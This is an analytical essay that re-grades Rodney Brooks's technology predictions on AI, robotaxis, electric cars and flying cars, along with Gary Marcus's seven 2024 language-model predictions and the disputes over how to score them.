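Brooks's grade is justified if "beyond deep learning" means whatever people in AI get excited about next. The field's history gives this reading some support. In his 2022 scorecard, Brooks listed earlier next big things, from Bayesian inference to constraint programming, and said that neural networks had already been the next big thing three times. An old technique can evidently become the next big thing again, so LLMs might qualify even though they are built on deep learning.

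But in the same 2022 post, before he knew the outcome, Brooks described the prediction as being about something "to replace Deep Learning". He considered candidates including transformers and foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks), and all of them seemed to him to be "derivatives of deep learning in one way or another". If the field produced nothing else, he wrote, he would "probably have to give myself a bad grade on this prediction". Two years later he gave himself a good grade, even though the technique that had won was a derivative of deep learning.

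In his January 2024 post, Brooks cut most of his old comments to save space, so people who read only the later tables won't see them. He announced the cut and told readers where to find the comments. One of them, from 2022, said that there was "still no completely new" candidate. In January 2026 he paraphrased the prediction as "something new and big" that everyone would accept, leaving out the words "beyond deep learning".

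Brooks's technical views make the generous reading harder to defend. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks (2025) expects academics to explore networks well beyond the simple artificial neurons, developed by 1960, that underlie AI's recent successes, but he doesn't expect a clear winner by 2036. When he explained the transformer in January 2025, he described layers of those same neurons, which multiply their inputs by stored weights and add the results. He had offered a defense in January 2023, suggesting that ChatGPT had enough extra machinery to count as neurosymbolic AI. He abandoned it a year later, writing that he had guessed neurosymbolic AI but that the answer was clearly LLMs.

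Still, "clearly false" is too strong. If the phrase means a different technique, the NET 2023 half is correct, because nothing had replaced deep learning before 2023. The BY 2027 half remains open until 31 December 2027. The leading systems of December 2026 are still deep neural networks, so a successor would have to become generally accepted within about a year.

The generous reading also creates a problem with dates. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Brooks accepts that the public was aware of it that December, but he maintains that it became the big thing only during 2023. The words "generally agreed upon" support him, since agreement takes time, but a judge who dated its emergence to December 2022 would have to colour NET 2023 red.

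If LLMs were the next big thing, Brooks was wrong to say that no earlier contender would succeed. People were already excited about transformers when he surveyed the candidates in January 2022. A year earlier, a reader commenting on his scorecard had asked him to address how transformers improve as they grow. In that scorecard, Brooks had likened GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, to a ouija board and predicted that its "random rants" would keep it out of any serious product. In January 2023 he wrote that LLMs "may find a niche", and a year later he called ChatGPT and its relatives the "indisputable next big thing".

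He never put these side predictions in his tables, so they have no colour. In January 2024 he also warned, again outside the tables, that another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might be "just around the corner", but none has come in the nearly three years since.

The condition about earlier papers adds little to his case, because almost any technique that became popular in 2023 would have had some precursor in print by 2018. Brooks himself explains his success by writing that "it always happens that way". He was about right on the timing of the next AI craze, but he repeatedly underrated the technology behind it while it was growing. On the original wording, and on his own reading of it in 2022, the grade should be "half correct, half open".

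### The agent with a long memory

Brooks also predicted a conversational agent that "carries long term context" and doesn't easily fall into recognizable, repeated patterns. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023 and deployed systems in 2025. He didn't label the second date, but he has graded it as if it were BY 2025.

In January 2023 he saw no sign of such an agent. He wrote that nobody seemed to have connected ChatGPT to a spoken system, and that it had shown no understanding of its interactions with a person over time. A year later he thought half the prediction had come true. People could now talk to ChatGPT aloud, though the prediction hadn't required speech, and it didn't fall into recognizable patterns. But it had no memory it could update, apart from its "token buffer", the recent text that a model can take into account at once.

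That objection was soon out of date. OpenAI began testing a memory feature for ChatGPT in February 2024, and in April 2025 it let the program draw on a user's past conversations. Google and Anthropic gave their assistants similar features during 2025. Typically the software saves notes about the user or searches old conversations, then adds what it finds to the text the model reads before answering, which leaves the model itself unchanged.

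In January 2026 Brooks nevertheless wrote, "I was too optimistic." He thought an LLM would need some separate mechanism, such as a memory for particular events, and that the model would probably have to be updated continuously. Work on these had "a ways to go" before it produced a coherent agent that talks as if it understands people's lives, emotions and expectations. In this comment he didn't mention the memory features that companies had already released.

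This grade looks too harsh under the 2018 wording. An assistant in 2026 can use something its user mentioned months earlier, which is long-term context in any ordinary sense. Saved notes are also a separate mechanism of roughly the kind Brooks asked for, even though they reach the model through the token buffer. He didn't originally require continuous updating or an understanding of emotions. He also didn't specify how much an agent must remember or how reliably, so a strict judge could still fail assistants that forget or mix up details. Such a judge might also point to the stock phrases that many readers now recognize as a chatbot's, but Brooks had already conceded that half of the prediction.

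He therefore read the "next big thing" prediction loosely and counted it as a hit, but read this one strictly and counted it as a miss. If he had only wanted to improve his record, he would have counted both as hits. But both grades fit his opinion that LLMs are a huge fashion and still lack something essential.

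## 2023–2026: robotaxis and the disputed driverless predictions

In his 2018 post, Brooks carefully defined a flying car but never defined a driverless one, although four of his predictions about taxis depend on the word. The omission hardly mattered while companies were still testing their cars with drivers on board. Once people in San Francisco could order a taxi with nobody at the wheel, whether he had been right or had made the worst mistake on his list depended on what "driverless" meant.

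Brooks described and dated the four predictions as follows:

| Date | Prediction | His comment in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| NET 2022 | A big American city gets the country's first driverless taxis, which run only between fixed stops and only in certain weather and at certain hours | The stops would be marked, like bus stops |
| NET 2025 | Ten major US cities have such services over a larger area, "where the cars are also used with drivers at other times" | It depends on when sensors are cheap enough to leave idle |
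| NET 2028 | The same kind of service "in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities" | The start would be very slow |
| NET 2032 | A driverless taxi in a major US city, offering "arbitrary pick and drop off locations, even in a restricted geographical area" | Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis can already do this |

Because of the copying error, his later tables give 2021 as the first date.

### Remote helpers and level 4

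Engineers grade automated driving from level 0, where a person does everything, to level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere a person could. A level 4 car does all the driving within set limits, such as a mapped area or good weather, and nobody has to be ready to take the wheel. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that people in 2018 had implicitly meant level 4 when they talked about self-driving cars. He thinks today's taxis only look like level 4, because they can get help from a human when they get stuck.

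The industry calls this help remote assistance. A worker in an operations centre looks at the car's camera images and answers a question or picks a path, while the software keeps steering and braking. In 2024, a Waymo carrying Brooks pulled in behind a parked truck with flashing lights and waited a long time before going round it. He guessed that someone had told the car to go round.

In remote driving, unlike remote assistance, the distant person steers the car. SAE International, the engineering body that publishes the levels of driving automation, added definitions of both terms in 2021. Under those definitions, a level 4 car may use remote assistance if it can bring itself to a safe stop without it. Brooks therefore holds robotaxis to a stricter standard than SAE does, though SAE added its definitions three years after he made his predictions.

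Official statistics don't settle how much help the cars get, because the best-known figures count only disengagements. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report each time the system switches off because of a fault or someone has to take control for safety. A worker who tells a car to go round a truck doesn't switch the system off, so the company doesn't report a disengagement.

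This difference came up in *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a Hacker News thread that calvinfo started about Brooks's 2026 scorecard. The commenter bhelkey pointed out that in 2024 Waymo had driven about 10,000 miles per disengagement and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, about 28,000, and argued that this was surely self-driving. Another commenter, strange_quark, who had apparently worked with such systems, replied that remote help doesn't count as a disengagement and that companies closely guard how often it happens. bhelkey had not known this, and agreed that a car needing help every five or ten minutes would not be level 4.

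### Cruise, Waymo, Zoox and Tesla

The dispute over what counts as a driverless taxi service began with Waymo, which in 2019 started carrying passengers in the Phoenix suburb of Chandler, Arizona, with no driver in the car. Brooks argued in January 2020 that this was not the first such service because Chandler was only the 84th largest city in the country, Waymo accepted only pre-approved customers, the cars did not run in the rain, and a remote human watched over every ride.

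Waymo opened the service to the general public in October 2020, which removed one of those reasons. Rain was never a good reason, because Brooks's prediction allowed for weather limits. Someone who counts the suburbs as part of Phoenix, the country's fifth-largest city, could say that the first driverless taxi service arrived more than a year before 2022. Most people would probably agree with Brooks about Chandler, but the question is more debatable than his green grade suggests.

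Cruise, controlled by General Motors, was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the middle of a big city, San Francisco. Its cars blocked traffic and got in the way of emergency vehicles. In 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them in front of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit them too, then dragged them about 20 feet because it was trying to pull over. Hiltzik recounted that the authorities ordered the robotaxis off the streets. Cruise suspended operations late that year, and General Motors shut down the programme in December 2024, after nearly a decade and $10 billion.

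Cruise also admitted in late 2023 that people had been assisting its cars a few percent of the time, which CNBC put at about once every five miles. In January 2024 Brooks decided on this basis that even the first, restricted taxi service had still not happened. He wrote "THIS IS NOT DRIVERLESS" and added that one had to assume the same of Waymo unless it clearly stated otherwise. He therefore initially ruled out Waymo's San Francisco service because of Cruise's figures.

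Waymo has grown quickly since then:

| Date | Areas with service | Estimated cars | Rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 3 | – | 4 million in the year |
| August 2025 | 5 | About 1,800 | – |
| September 2026 | 14 | More than 3,600 | 1.5 million that month in California alone |

Sources differ on how many areas Waymo serves. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported 14 after Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened at the start of September. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) had already reported 15 in August. The technology writer Mario Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, gave 13, but he listed 11 older areas and 3 new ones, which total 14.

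Waymo doesn't say how many cars it has in each city, so the 2026 fleet figure is the sum of the minimums in Bloomberg's estimates, which Herger reproduced. Bloomberg estimated that Waymo has more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix, and only dozens each in San Antonio and Denver.

Waymo opened its service to the public gradually in several new cities. Anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a car from 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Waymo was expanding its service in five areas within a single week, as Lambert reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026). Denver is a new kind of test because it regularly gets heavy snow. In January 2026, Brooks noted that Waymo was making no promises about snowy cities.

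The growth has had setbacks. On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across large parts of San Francisco, and stopped Waymos blocked many intersections. Waymo explained three days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a human to confirm that they may go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. So many requests arrived at once that the answers were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the jams. The company paused the service and promised software that would let the cars act more decisively in an outage.

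Brooks concluded that Waymo had too few people on duty and that its cars still need a lot of human help. Waymo's account of a backlog supports the first conclusion. The incident is also strong evidence that the cars can depend on people in an emergency, but Waymo said they asked for help only "occasionally", so they may have crossed most of the 7,000 signals without it.

On 19 May 2026 Waymo also took its cars off freeways after several safety incidents, and it let them back on at the end of July. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that Californians took about 315,000 rides a week in June and about 288,000 in July and August, then a record 357,000 in September. The dip coincided with the freeway pause, although he could not prove that the pause caused it.

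Neither of the other two companies affects the grades much. Zoox uses vehicles with no steering wheel or pedals. In January 2026 it was giving applicants free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. By July it had expanded its San Francisco service area, but Brooks wrote that the service was still not really available to the public.

Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in 2025 with 30 cars and an employee in each front passenger seat. By October it had reported at least seven accidents. That month Elon Musk said there would be 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year, and in November he said the fleet would double, which would make 60. In mid-December there were reports of Teslas driving in Austin with nobody inside, though paying customers still rode with a monitor. In July 2026 Brooks refused to count Tesla because, by his account, every one of its taxis had a human in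 the front or in a car behind.

### How often do people step in?

Brooks's case against Waymo depends heavily on how much help its cars need. In January 2025 he wrote that, according to reports, a remote human intervened every one to two miles. A year later he wrote "every few miles". He named no source for either figure. In the Hacker News thread on *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01*, a commenter called Animats doubted the first figure because passengers would notice if the car kept stopping to wait for an answer. Another, sashank_1509, had heard from friends that the cars really went more than 100 miles between interventions.

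Much better evidence became available in November 2026, when Hubbard examined the data that Waymo had filed with California's regulator for July to September. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state, and the remote team helped them at 161,824 stops. That is about one such stop every 206 miles, or roughly four for every 100 rides. The rate per mile was the same in the previous quarter.

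If these stops include all the help the cars received, Brooks's estimate of one to two miles was wrong by a factor of at least 100, unless the cars improved enormously in under two years. But a count of stops could leave out any help that workers gave while a car was still moving. The true rate of assistance could therefore be a good deal higher, though it would have to be very much higher for his estimate to be right.

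In March 2025 Brooks predicted that the rate of human intervention would decide whether the companies make a profit. People expected driverless taxis to transform the economics of the business by removing the driver's wages, but every remote worker reduces that saving. A commenter called kqr thought the rate mattered less than it seems, because automation paid off in factories once one operator could look after eight machines.

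The California figures come to about 1,760 stops a day, or 73 an hour. If each took a worker five minutes, an average of six people would be busy at any moment, in a state where Waymo has more than 2,000 cars. The five minutes is a guess, and a company has to staff for its worst hour, as the power cut showed. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Even so, remote assistance seems unlikely to be the main thing now keeping Waymo from making a profit.

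Empty driving may be a bigger cost. In the same quarter, Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles without a passenger, up from 41.1% the quarter before. Hubbard suggests that the fleet grew faster than demand, or that cars were getting into position for new areas.

### Eight years early

In January 2025, Brooks wrote next to his NET 2032 prediction that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. But he did not mark himself too pessimistic, because there were humans in the loop and regular riders knew that the cars were less flexible than human drivers about where they would stop. He introduced his hemming and hawing grade in the same post for cases of this kind.

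Readers on Hacker News objected within days. One of them, coderintherye, accused Brooks of moving the goalposts once Waymo had broken his prediction. Another, sashank_1509, thought no service could satisfy him. Even if Waymo's cars needed help only once every 1,000 miles, the commenter wrote, Brooks could apply that rate to the 3.26 trillion miles that people drove in the United States in 2024, get 3.26 billion interventions, and say this was clearly not self-driving. The commenter added that he could keep doing this until Waymo disconnected its cars from the internet. A year later, bhelkey called his approach "rules lawyering".

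Brooks's critics are right that his standard is unreachable as it stands. He has never said how rarely a car must request human help to count as driverless. Taken literally, "no humans in the loop" excludes even a car that requests help once a year.

The complaint about moving goalposts is weaker, because Brooks had publicly objected to remote human involvement for years before the San Francisco service threatened his record. In January 2019, when every robotaxi service still had safety drivers on board, he commented that truly driverless meant no human driver in the vehicle, "or even operating it remotely". A year later he counted remote supervision against Waymo's service in Chandler.

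Still, he wrote that comment a year after the prediction, and Waymo's remote staff advise the cars without operating them. The original post also partly supports his critics. It mentions the unoccupied cars that Waymo had just put on the road in Arizona and repeats a tweet that called them the first "driverless driverless cars", a joke about earlier test cars, which had carried people in the front seats. In that passage, at least, "driverless" meant that nobody was in the car to drive it.

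Brooks's defenders blame the companies for the confusion. "It's the companies doing the lawyering", strange_quark wrote. Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who covered the scorecard on his blog, quoted a New York Times article on how companies avoided mentioning remote assistance for years because an illusion of complete autonomy attracted attention and investors. Brooks complains, with some justification, that the public received less than the companies had promised.

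But he had predicted when a certain kind of taxi would exist, not whether the companies would keep their promises. His 2018 comment compared the service it would give passengers with that of Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis. A Waymo passenger gets a ride across town in a car with no driver, though people may be assisting it remotely.

Brooks's complaint about drop-offs has a firmer basis in the original wording, which does say "arbitrary". He took about two dozen Waymo rides in 2025, and the cars rarely let him out at his door. Sometimes they stopped half a block away in the rain, and he couldn't change this. But passengers can ask for any address in the service area. Even with a half-block walk, that is much closer to an Uber than to the alternative he had in mind in 2018, a set of marked stops like those for buses.

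His 2018 condition that only sustainable businesses would count is a better defence, but he didn't use it when he graded this prediction. Waymo was taking in only about $350 million a year at the start of 2026, after spending what he thinks was well over $10 billion, and nobody outside the company has shown that it makes money. He could have said in January 2025 that the business he predicted did not exist yet.

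That defence gets harder to maintain as the service grows. Brooks set his own test in the same scorecard, outside the tables. Waymo had to expand fast enough, and come close enough to profitability, to raise the money for all the large American cities. If it failed within two years, he thought, the large-scale use of "watered down autonomy" would be dead for at least a decade. With the two years nearly over, Waymo has gone from three areas to 14 and was considering a stock market listing at around $100 billion, so it has met the condition on expansion and perhaps the one on raising money.

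On the ordinary meaning of its words, the prediction failed by a wide margin. Brooks could have recorded a clear red but chose a new grade instead. He also seems to regard the matter as closed. In July 2026 he counted six car predictions still open, with dates from 2031 to 2045. His table has seven such dates, so his count is right only if he has already settled NET 2032. In the same post he explained that, where something has arrived in a different form from the one everyone promised, "I do want to claim accuracy in my predictions". By then he was treating the hemming and hawing grade, which began as a way of not deciding, as close to a hit.

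### One rule for fifty cities

He applied a different rule to the claim that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest cities before 2028. When he graded it early, in July 2026, he said he had originally meant "really driverless" but would now let services like Waymo's qualify. Cars with a safety driver in a front seat would still not count.

If a Waymo counts as a driverless taxi for the 50-city claim, it is hard to see why it doesn't count as one for the NET 2032 prediction. Brooks relaxed his definition where doing so didn't hurt his score, but kept the strict one where relaxing it would have made his prediction a miss.

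There is a more charitable way to read this. He may only have meant that he would be right about the 50 cities even on his critics' terms, and a person can argue like that without accepting those terms. But then he should have shown what happens to every taxi prediction on both readings:

| Prediction | By its ordinary meaning | By Brooks's strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted service, NET 2022 | Correct, unless the Phoenix suburbs count | Correct, and still hasn't happened |
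| Ten cities, NET 2025 | Correct: Waymo was in three areas at the end of 2024 | Correct, and still hasn't happened |
| 50 of the 100 biggest cities, NET 2028 | Open until the end of 2027, probably correct | Almost certainly correct |
| Arbitrary pick-up and drop-off, NET 2032 | Wrong: it happened about eight years too soon | Still open, with no miss so far |

The definition of "driverless" changes only one verdict from right to wrong, but that verdict is important because it concerns the boldest of the four predictions. NET 2032 ruled out an event for fourteen years, while the other three ruled out events for four to ten.

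Brooks's prediction that Waymo will not reach 50 cities by the end of 2027 is also less safe than he suggested. He reasoned that Waymo would double from five cities to ten in 2026 and would then have to quintuple in 2027. Waymo had already reached 14 by September 2026. If it grew by the same factor in 2027, it would have about 39 cities, still short of 50.

But the 14 are metropolitan areas, and the prediction is about the 100 biggest cities, a list that counts large suburbs separately. Chandler was 84th by Brooks's own account, and San Jose is a big city inside the San Francisco service area. Counting cities therefore gives a starting number higher than 14. Brooks will probably still be right, but he would have been wiser to wait until the end of 2027 before grading it.

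His dates for the spread of driverless taxis look good even if they are read as estimates rather than earliest dates. He predicted that the taxis would reach ten cities in 2025 or later, and Waymo did so in 2026. He was wrong about the order, because he expected taxis with marked stops to cover 50 cities before taxis could pick people up anywhere in one city, but a taxi service with flexible stops came before the tenth city.

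Brooks had expected cities to adapt to driverless cars with special lanes, areas closed to human drivers and official stopping places. He also expected operators to put drivers in the same cars when they couldn't run alone. Waymo needed almost none of this because it built cars that could handle ordinary streets. In several of his correct predictions, Brooks said that some part of this scheme would not appear before a certain year. Those predictions are correct partly because driverless cars developed differently from how he expected, which marking them green doesn't show.

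### The rest of the car table

These are his remaining predictions about roads and traffic that had not come up for a grade by 2022:

| Prediction | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless package delivery in a small part of a major city | NET 2023 | Correct, unless a trial counts |
| A freeway lane where driverless cars communicate and travel faster and closer together | NET 2024 | Correct, but nobody is building one |
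| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | NET 2027, BY 2031 | First date almost certainly correct, second in doubt |
| Driverless taxis on every street of Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | NET 2035 | Open |
| Most US cities have such bans in most of their downtown | NET 2045 | Open |
| Private cars travel between parts of a city on underground pallets at over 100 mph | NIML | Open |
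| A car uses a programmed answer to the trolley problem in a real accident | NIML | Open |

The trolley problem is a philosophers' puzzle about whether to sacrifice one person to save several, and Brooks doubts that any car will ever face it. The package prediction is awkward to grade because in 2021 a start-up called Nuro began delivering Domino's pizzas in part of Houston in small vehicles with no room for a driver. Someone who counts a pizza as a package and a trial as a service would mark Brooks wrong, although his condition about viable businesses excludes the trial. Brooks thinks that no city except perhaps Singapore has even considered the bans he predicted, and in July 2026 he described his 2031 date for them as "in grave danger".

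#### Electric cars

Brooks predicted that electric cars would not make up 30% of US car sales before 2027, or nearly all of them before 2038. He counts only cars that run purely on batteries, whose share was 5.3% at the start of 2022 and 8.9% in the third quarter of 2024. It fell below 8% in the first half of 2025, then jumped to a record 10.5% in the third quarter as buyers hurried to use a federal tax credit that ended on 30 September. For 2025 as a whole, it was under 8.5%.

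The 30% prediction is therefore safe, and plug-in hybrids would add only a few points if Brooks had included them. In 2018, a reader commenting on the original post expected electric cars to take half the US market by 2030, and Brooks remembers that his pessimism greatly offended enthusiasts. He wrote in January 2024 that the date had looked too pessimistic a year earlier, before growth slowed.

However, the date was a poor guide to when electric cars will reach 30%, and Brooks himself calls it "wildly optimistic". He had put electric cars among the easy technologies, and he now attributes their slow sales to the trouble city dwellers have with charging, the cost of tyres and the end of subsidies. His comparison with Norway, where 89% of new cars were fully electric in 2024, suggests that government policy can matter more than how hard a technology is to build.

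#### Flying cars

Brooks predicts that nobody will be able to buy a flying car at any price before 2036. He doesn't expect flying cars to make up 0.01% of American cars, or about 26,000 vehicles, before 2042, or 0.1% in his lifetime. All three predictions are still open, and little in the industry so far suggests they will prove wrong.

Most of the money has gone into electric helicopters with several rotors, which their makers hope to run as air taxis. In 2022 analysts forecast that such services would earn $1.5 billion worldwide in 2025. Brooks puts the actual figure at zero. The German company Volocopter, which had raised $352 million, went into receivership, and its rival Lilium declared bankruptcy twice. In April 2025 the American company Joby showed that its aircraft could switch from rising vertically to flying forwards, and in November it flew a piloted test vehicle between two places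 in Dubai. These flights are real progress, but they are still far from a taxi service, and even further from a flying car.

Single-seat aircraft for private buyers come closer to the prediction. A Wall Street Journal reporter trained for seven days, and was repeatedly sick, before flying the $190,000 Pivotal Helix, which may fly only over water or private farmland. The Helix fails almost every condition Brooks set in 2018, including the requirement that it drive on roads.

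The best candidate for proving Brooks wrong is the Model A from Alef, a Californian company. A commenter on the 2026 scorecard thought it would do so soon, since Alef had begun manufacturing. Another replied that there was no video of the vehicle changing from a car into an aircraft, and that Alef would at first certify it for only about 25 miles an hour on the road. Brooks's definition requires a flying car to be able to drive anywhere an ordinary car can, including freeways, so a vehicle with that limit would not count.

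## 2024: seven predictions about language models and the dispute over "7/7"

Brooks's taxi predictions left one important word undefined. Marcus's predictions for 2024 left nearly all of them undefined, because he fitted seven predictions into a tweet. On 10 March 2024 he forecast that, during the year:

1. There would be 7 to 10 models at the level of GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's best.
2. There would be "no massive advance", which he glossed as no GPT-5, or a disappointing one.
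3. AI companies would fight price wars.
4. Nobody would have much of a moat, a lasting advantage that keeps competitors away.
5. Nobody would find a robust fix for hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots make with confidence.
6. There would be "modest lasting corporate adoption".
7. Profits would be modest, and 7 to 10 companies would split them.

Several of these predictions come from a single argument. Mind Matters (2024) reprinted a passage from that November in which Marcus argued that every company was reaching roughly the same level, so language models would become a commodity, price wars would hold revenue down, and the cost of chips would use up the profits. If the first step was right, the third, fourth and seventh predictions were likely to follow. Seven correct predictions would therefore be less impressive than seven on unrelated questions.

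### Marcus grades himself

In his January 2025 review, Marcus judged all seven predictions "pretty much right on the money". He allowed a "possible asterisk" for o3, a model OpenAI had announced in December but not yet released. He later shortened the verdict to "7/7 correct".

In the same review, he admitted some errors outside the seven. He wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors" because he had doubted that OpenAI would get another big funding round, and it got one at a valuation of more than $150 billion. He gave himself partial credit for predicting that people would see 2024 as the year of AI disillusionment, though he now called that overstated. AI-generated misinformation had spread, but with less effect than he had feared. He had also suggested that OpenAI might someday be seen as another WeWork, the office-rental company that went bankrupt after investors valued it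 at tens of billions of dollars, but this remained unconfirmed.

None of this affects the score, because Marcus counted only what was in the tweet. His own grades would total 7.5 out of 9 if they included the funding round as a miss and disillusionment as half a point. The tweet listing the seven predictions had been public since March, but he called them his core predictions the following January, when he knew how the year had gone.

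### Habryka's audit

Marcus asked Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many members expect AI to advance fast, to critique the seven predictions. Habryka gave him 3.25 out of 7.

The audit dates from about the end of June 2025. *AI #123*, an issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter, covered it in the week that the US Senate rejected a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* (Zvi, 2025) discussed that vote on 1 July. Habryka therefore had six months of hindsight that Marcus had lacked in January. GPT-5 had still not been announced, and a Metaculus question about its announcement (H559, 2023) resolved on 7 August 2025.

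For each prediction Habryka asked what the opposite would have been, and then which of the two fitted 2024 better:

| Prediction | Habryka's opposite | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 GPT-4-level models | Fewer than 7, or more than 10 | 0.35 |
| No massive advance | There was a massive advance | 0 |
| Price wars | Companies don't often have to cut prices to stay competitive | 1 |
| Very little moat | A leading company can make a lot of money without worrying much about competitors | 0.8 |
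| No robust fix for hallucinations | None written out | 1 |
| Modest lasting adoption | Adoption is almost zero, or among the fastest of any technology in US history | 0 |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | Returns are very low or very high, and very few or very many companies make most of the profit | 0.1 |

He thought a total of 4 would be reasonable too, and that 5 would be "seriously stretching things".

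On the first item, he cited a list from the research group Epoch AI, which estimates the computation used to train each model. He counted at least 20 models from 2024 that used about as much as GPT-4 or more, made by over ten companies. Against "no massive advance" he cited reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. He considered them roughly the biggest step since the transformer. On adoption, he argued that even slow-moving industries were rushing to put AI into their products. On profits, he pointed out that the chip maker Nvidia was earning more than the combined running costs of OpenAI and Anthropic.

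Inversion is a good way to test a vague prediction, because the grader has to state what a miss would have looked like. But the result depends on how the grader words the opposite. Adoption can be fast without being among the fastest in American history, in which case neither the prediction nor its opposite fits. An opposite that extreme should help the forecaster, since it is harder for the facts to match. The moat prediction probably benefited from this, because hardly anyone thinks that an AI company can ignore its competitors, and the prediction looks good by comparison.

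### Marcus's reply

Marcus called the audit "incredibly uncharitable" and suspected motivated reasoning. The zero for the second item annoyed him most. He wrote that practically everybody had thought GPT-5 was imminent, and that he had taken a risk by saying it wasn't. He also said that Habryka had made up his own definition of profits. He argued that the many companies that had tried AI had not necessarily adopted it, and that plenty of surveys had found companies disappointed with the return. On the model count, he said that only about two models of that class had existed when he wrote the tweet, and that his prediction of many more had surprised people.

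He offered to answer a balanced study of his predictions going back to 1998 in more detail. (A machine-graded dataset of his claims appeared in 2026.)

Some people who joined the argument sided with Marcus. One was surprised to agree with him on nearly everything, saying that there had been no GPT-5, that the gains from making models bigger had seemed to slow after GPT-4, and that even enthusiasts had trouble getting useful work out of AI. Others agreed with him only about adoption or only about profits.

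A more conciliatory commenter thought that Marcus and Habryka had been listening to different people. By mid-2023, many people in Habryka's circle expected dozens of GPT-4-level models soon, because they had estimated how many chips Nvidia would make. A forecast of 7 to 10 sounded ambitious to Marcus's acquaintances and timid to Habryka's. This is probably right, so neither man could settle how bold the prediction was by recalling what his friends thought.

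### Facts or wording?

Two other people graded the list. Zvi broadly agreed with Habryka, and a pseudonymous writer called lhl had marked the first four items at the very end of 2024:

| Prediction | Marcus | Habryka | Zvi | lhl | What they disagree about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of models | Right | 0.35 | Wrong | Right | Mostly facts |
| No massive advance | Right, with an asterisk | 0 | Partly right | Wrong | Mostly wording |
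| Price wars | Right | 1 | Right | Half | Wording |
| Little moat | Right | 0.8 | Partly right | Half | Wording |
| Hallucinations | Right | 1 | Right | – | Nothing |
| Adoption | Right | 0 | Wrong | – | Both |
| Profits | Right | 0.1 | Partly right | – | Wording |

The facts are mostly not in dispute, but Marcus's score could range from about two to six out of seven, depending on how the disputes about wording are settled. Even if they all go his way, he misses the prediction about the number of models.

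#### The number of models

In *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, the programmer Willison (2024) counted 70 models from 18 organisations that ranked above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. So the prediction was too low whether one counts models or organisations, and whether one measures the models by training or by users' votes.

The prediction can still be correct under a stricter definition of "GPT-4-level". lhl listed only models "solidly" in that class, and they came from nine companies besides OpenAI. Counting one model per company, including OpenAI, gives ten, the top of Marcus's range. He never said he was counting companies, but his seventh prediction, which has profits split the same number of ways, suggests he may have been.

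Marcus was right about the direction. Willison recalls that no other laboratory had beaten GPT-4 by the end of 2023, and that Google was the first to do so, in February 2024. A prediction of "seven or more" would clearly have been correct. Marcus got it wrong by adding an upper limit that his argument didn't need, since a market with 18 suppliers is even more of a commodity market than one with ten.

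#### The massive advance

Nobody disputes that OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 and announced o3 on 20 December. Willison explained that the design was new because companies had previously improved their models mainly by using more computation in training, and now a model could also solve harder problems by using more computation while it answered. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, lhl reported scores of 67.2 for the small version of o1 and 32.5 for GPT-4.

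These results suggest that the caveat about o3 was too limited. Marcus's hesitation over o3 was fair, since few outsiders had tried it, and one commenter noted that the version OpenAI eventually released was not the one it had announced. But customers had already been using o1 for months when Marcus graded his predictions.

Some commenters doubted that reasoning models mattered much. One thought that they failed in the same ways as older models, and that OpenAI had launched them as a distraction because it couldn't produce a good GPT-5 in time. Marcus made a milder version of the argument in Fortune in February 2025, writing that OpenAI had implicitly conceded that larger clusters and more data would not be enough to get it to GPT-5. If so, he was right about the limits of making models bigger. But reasoning models were still an advance, achieved by a different route, and companies across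 the industry soon built on them.

The rest of the dispute is about how to read the bracketed phrase "no GPT-5". Marcus treated it as his explicit yardstick, so that the prediction held if no GPT-5 appeared. Habryka treated it as an example of what a massive advance might look like. On Marcus's reading, the outcome depends partly on what OpenAI calls its products. Another commenter observed that the prediction could have failed if OpenAI had given the same model a different name.

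*Grading my 2024 AI predictions* has the same problem with a January 2024 prediction that a noticeably better GPT-5 or GPT-4.5 would come out that year. OpenAI released neither, but its GPT-4o and o1 seemed to the author about as capable as a GPT-4.5 would have been, so the author marked the prediction "unclear". Marcus had predicted the opposite on much the same question and gave himself the full point.

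Half a point seems about right. There was no GPT-5, but there was a massive advance, and Marcus had put the massive advance first.

#### How bold was "no GPT-5"?

Habryka doubted that anyone had seriously expected GPT-5 so soon. OpenAI had taken almost three years to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so a release by the end of 2024 would have been quick. Someone in the discussion then looked up old prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the price serves as a probability:

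| When people were betting | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to January 2024 | GPT-5 released or announced in 2023 | Never above 13% |
| January 2024 | GPT-5 before January 2025 | 76% |

Habryka was right about 2023, but Marcus was right that most people expected GPT-5 in 2024. At the start of that year, the median guess for its release was September.

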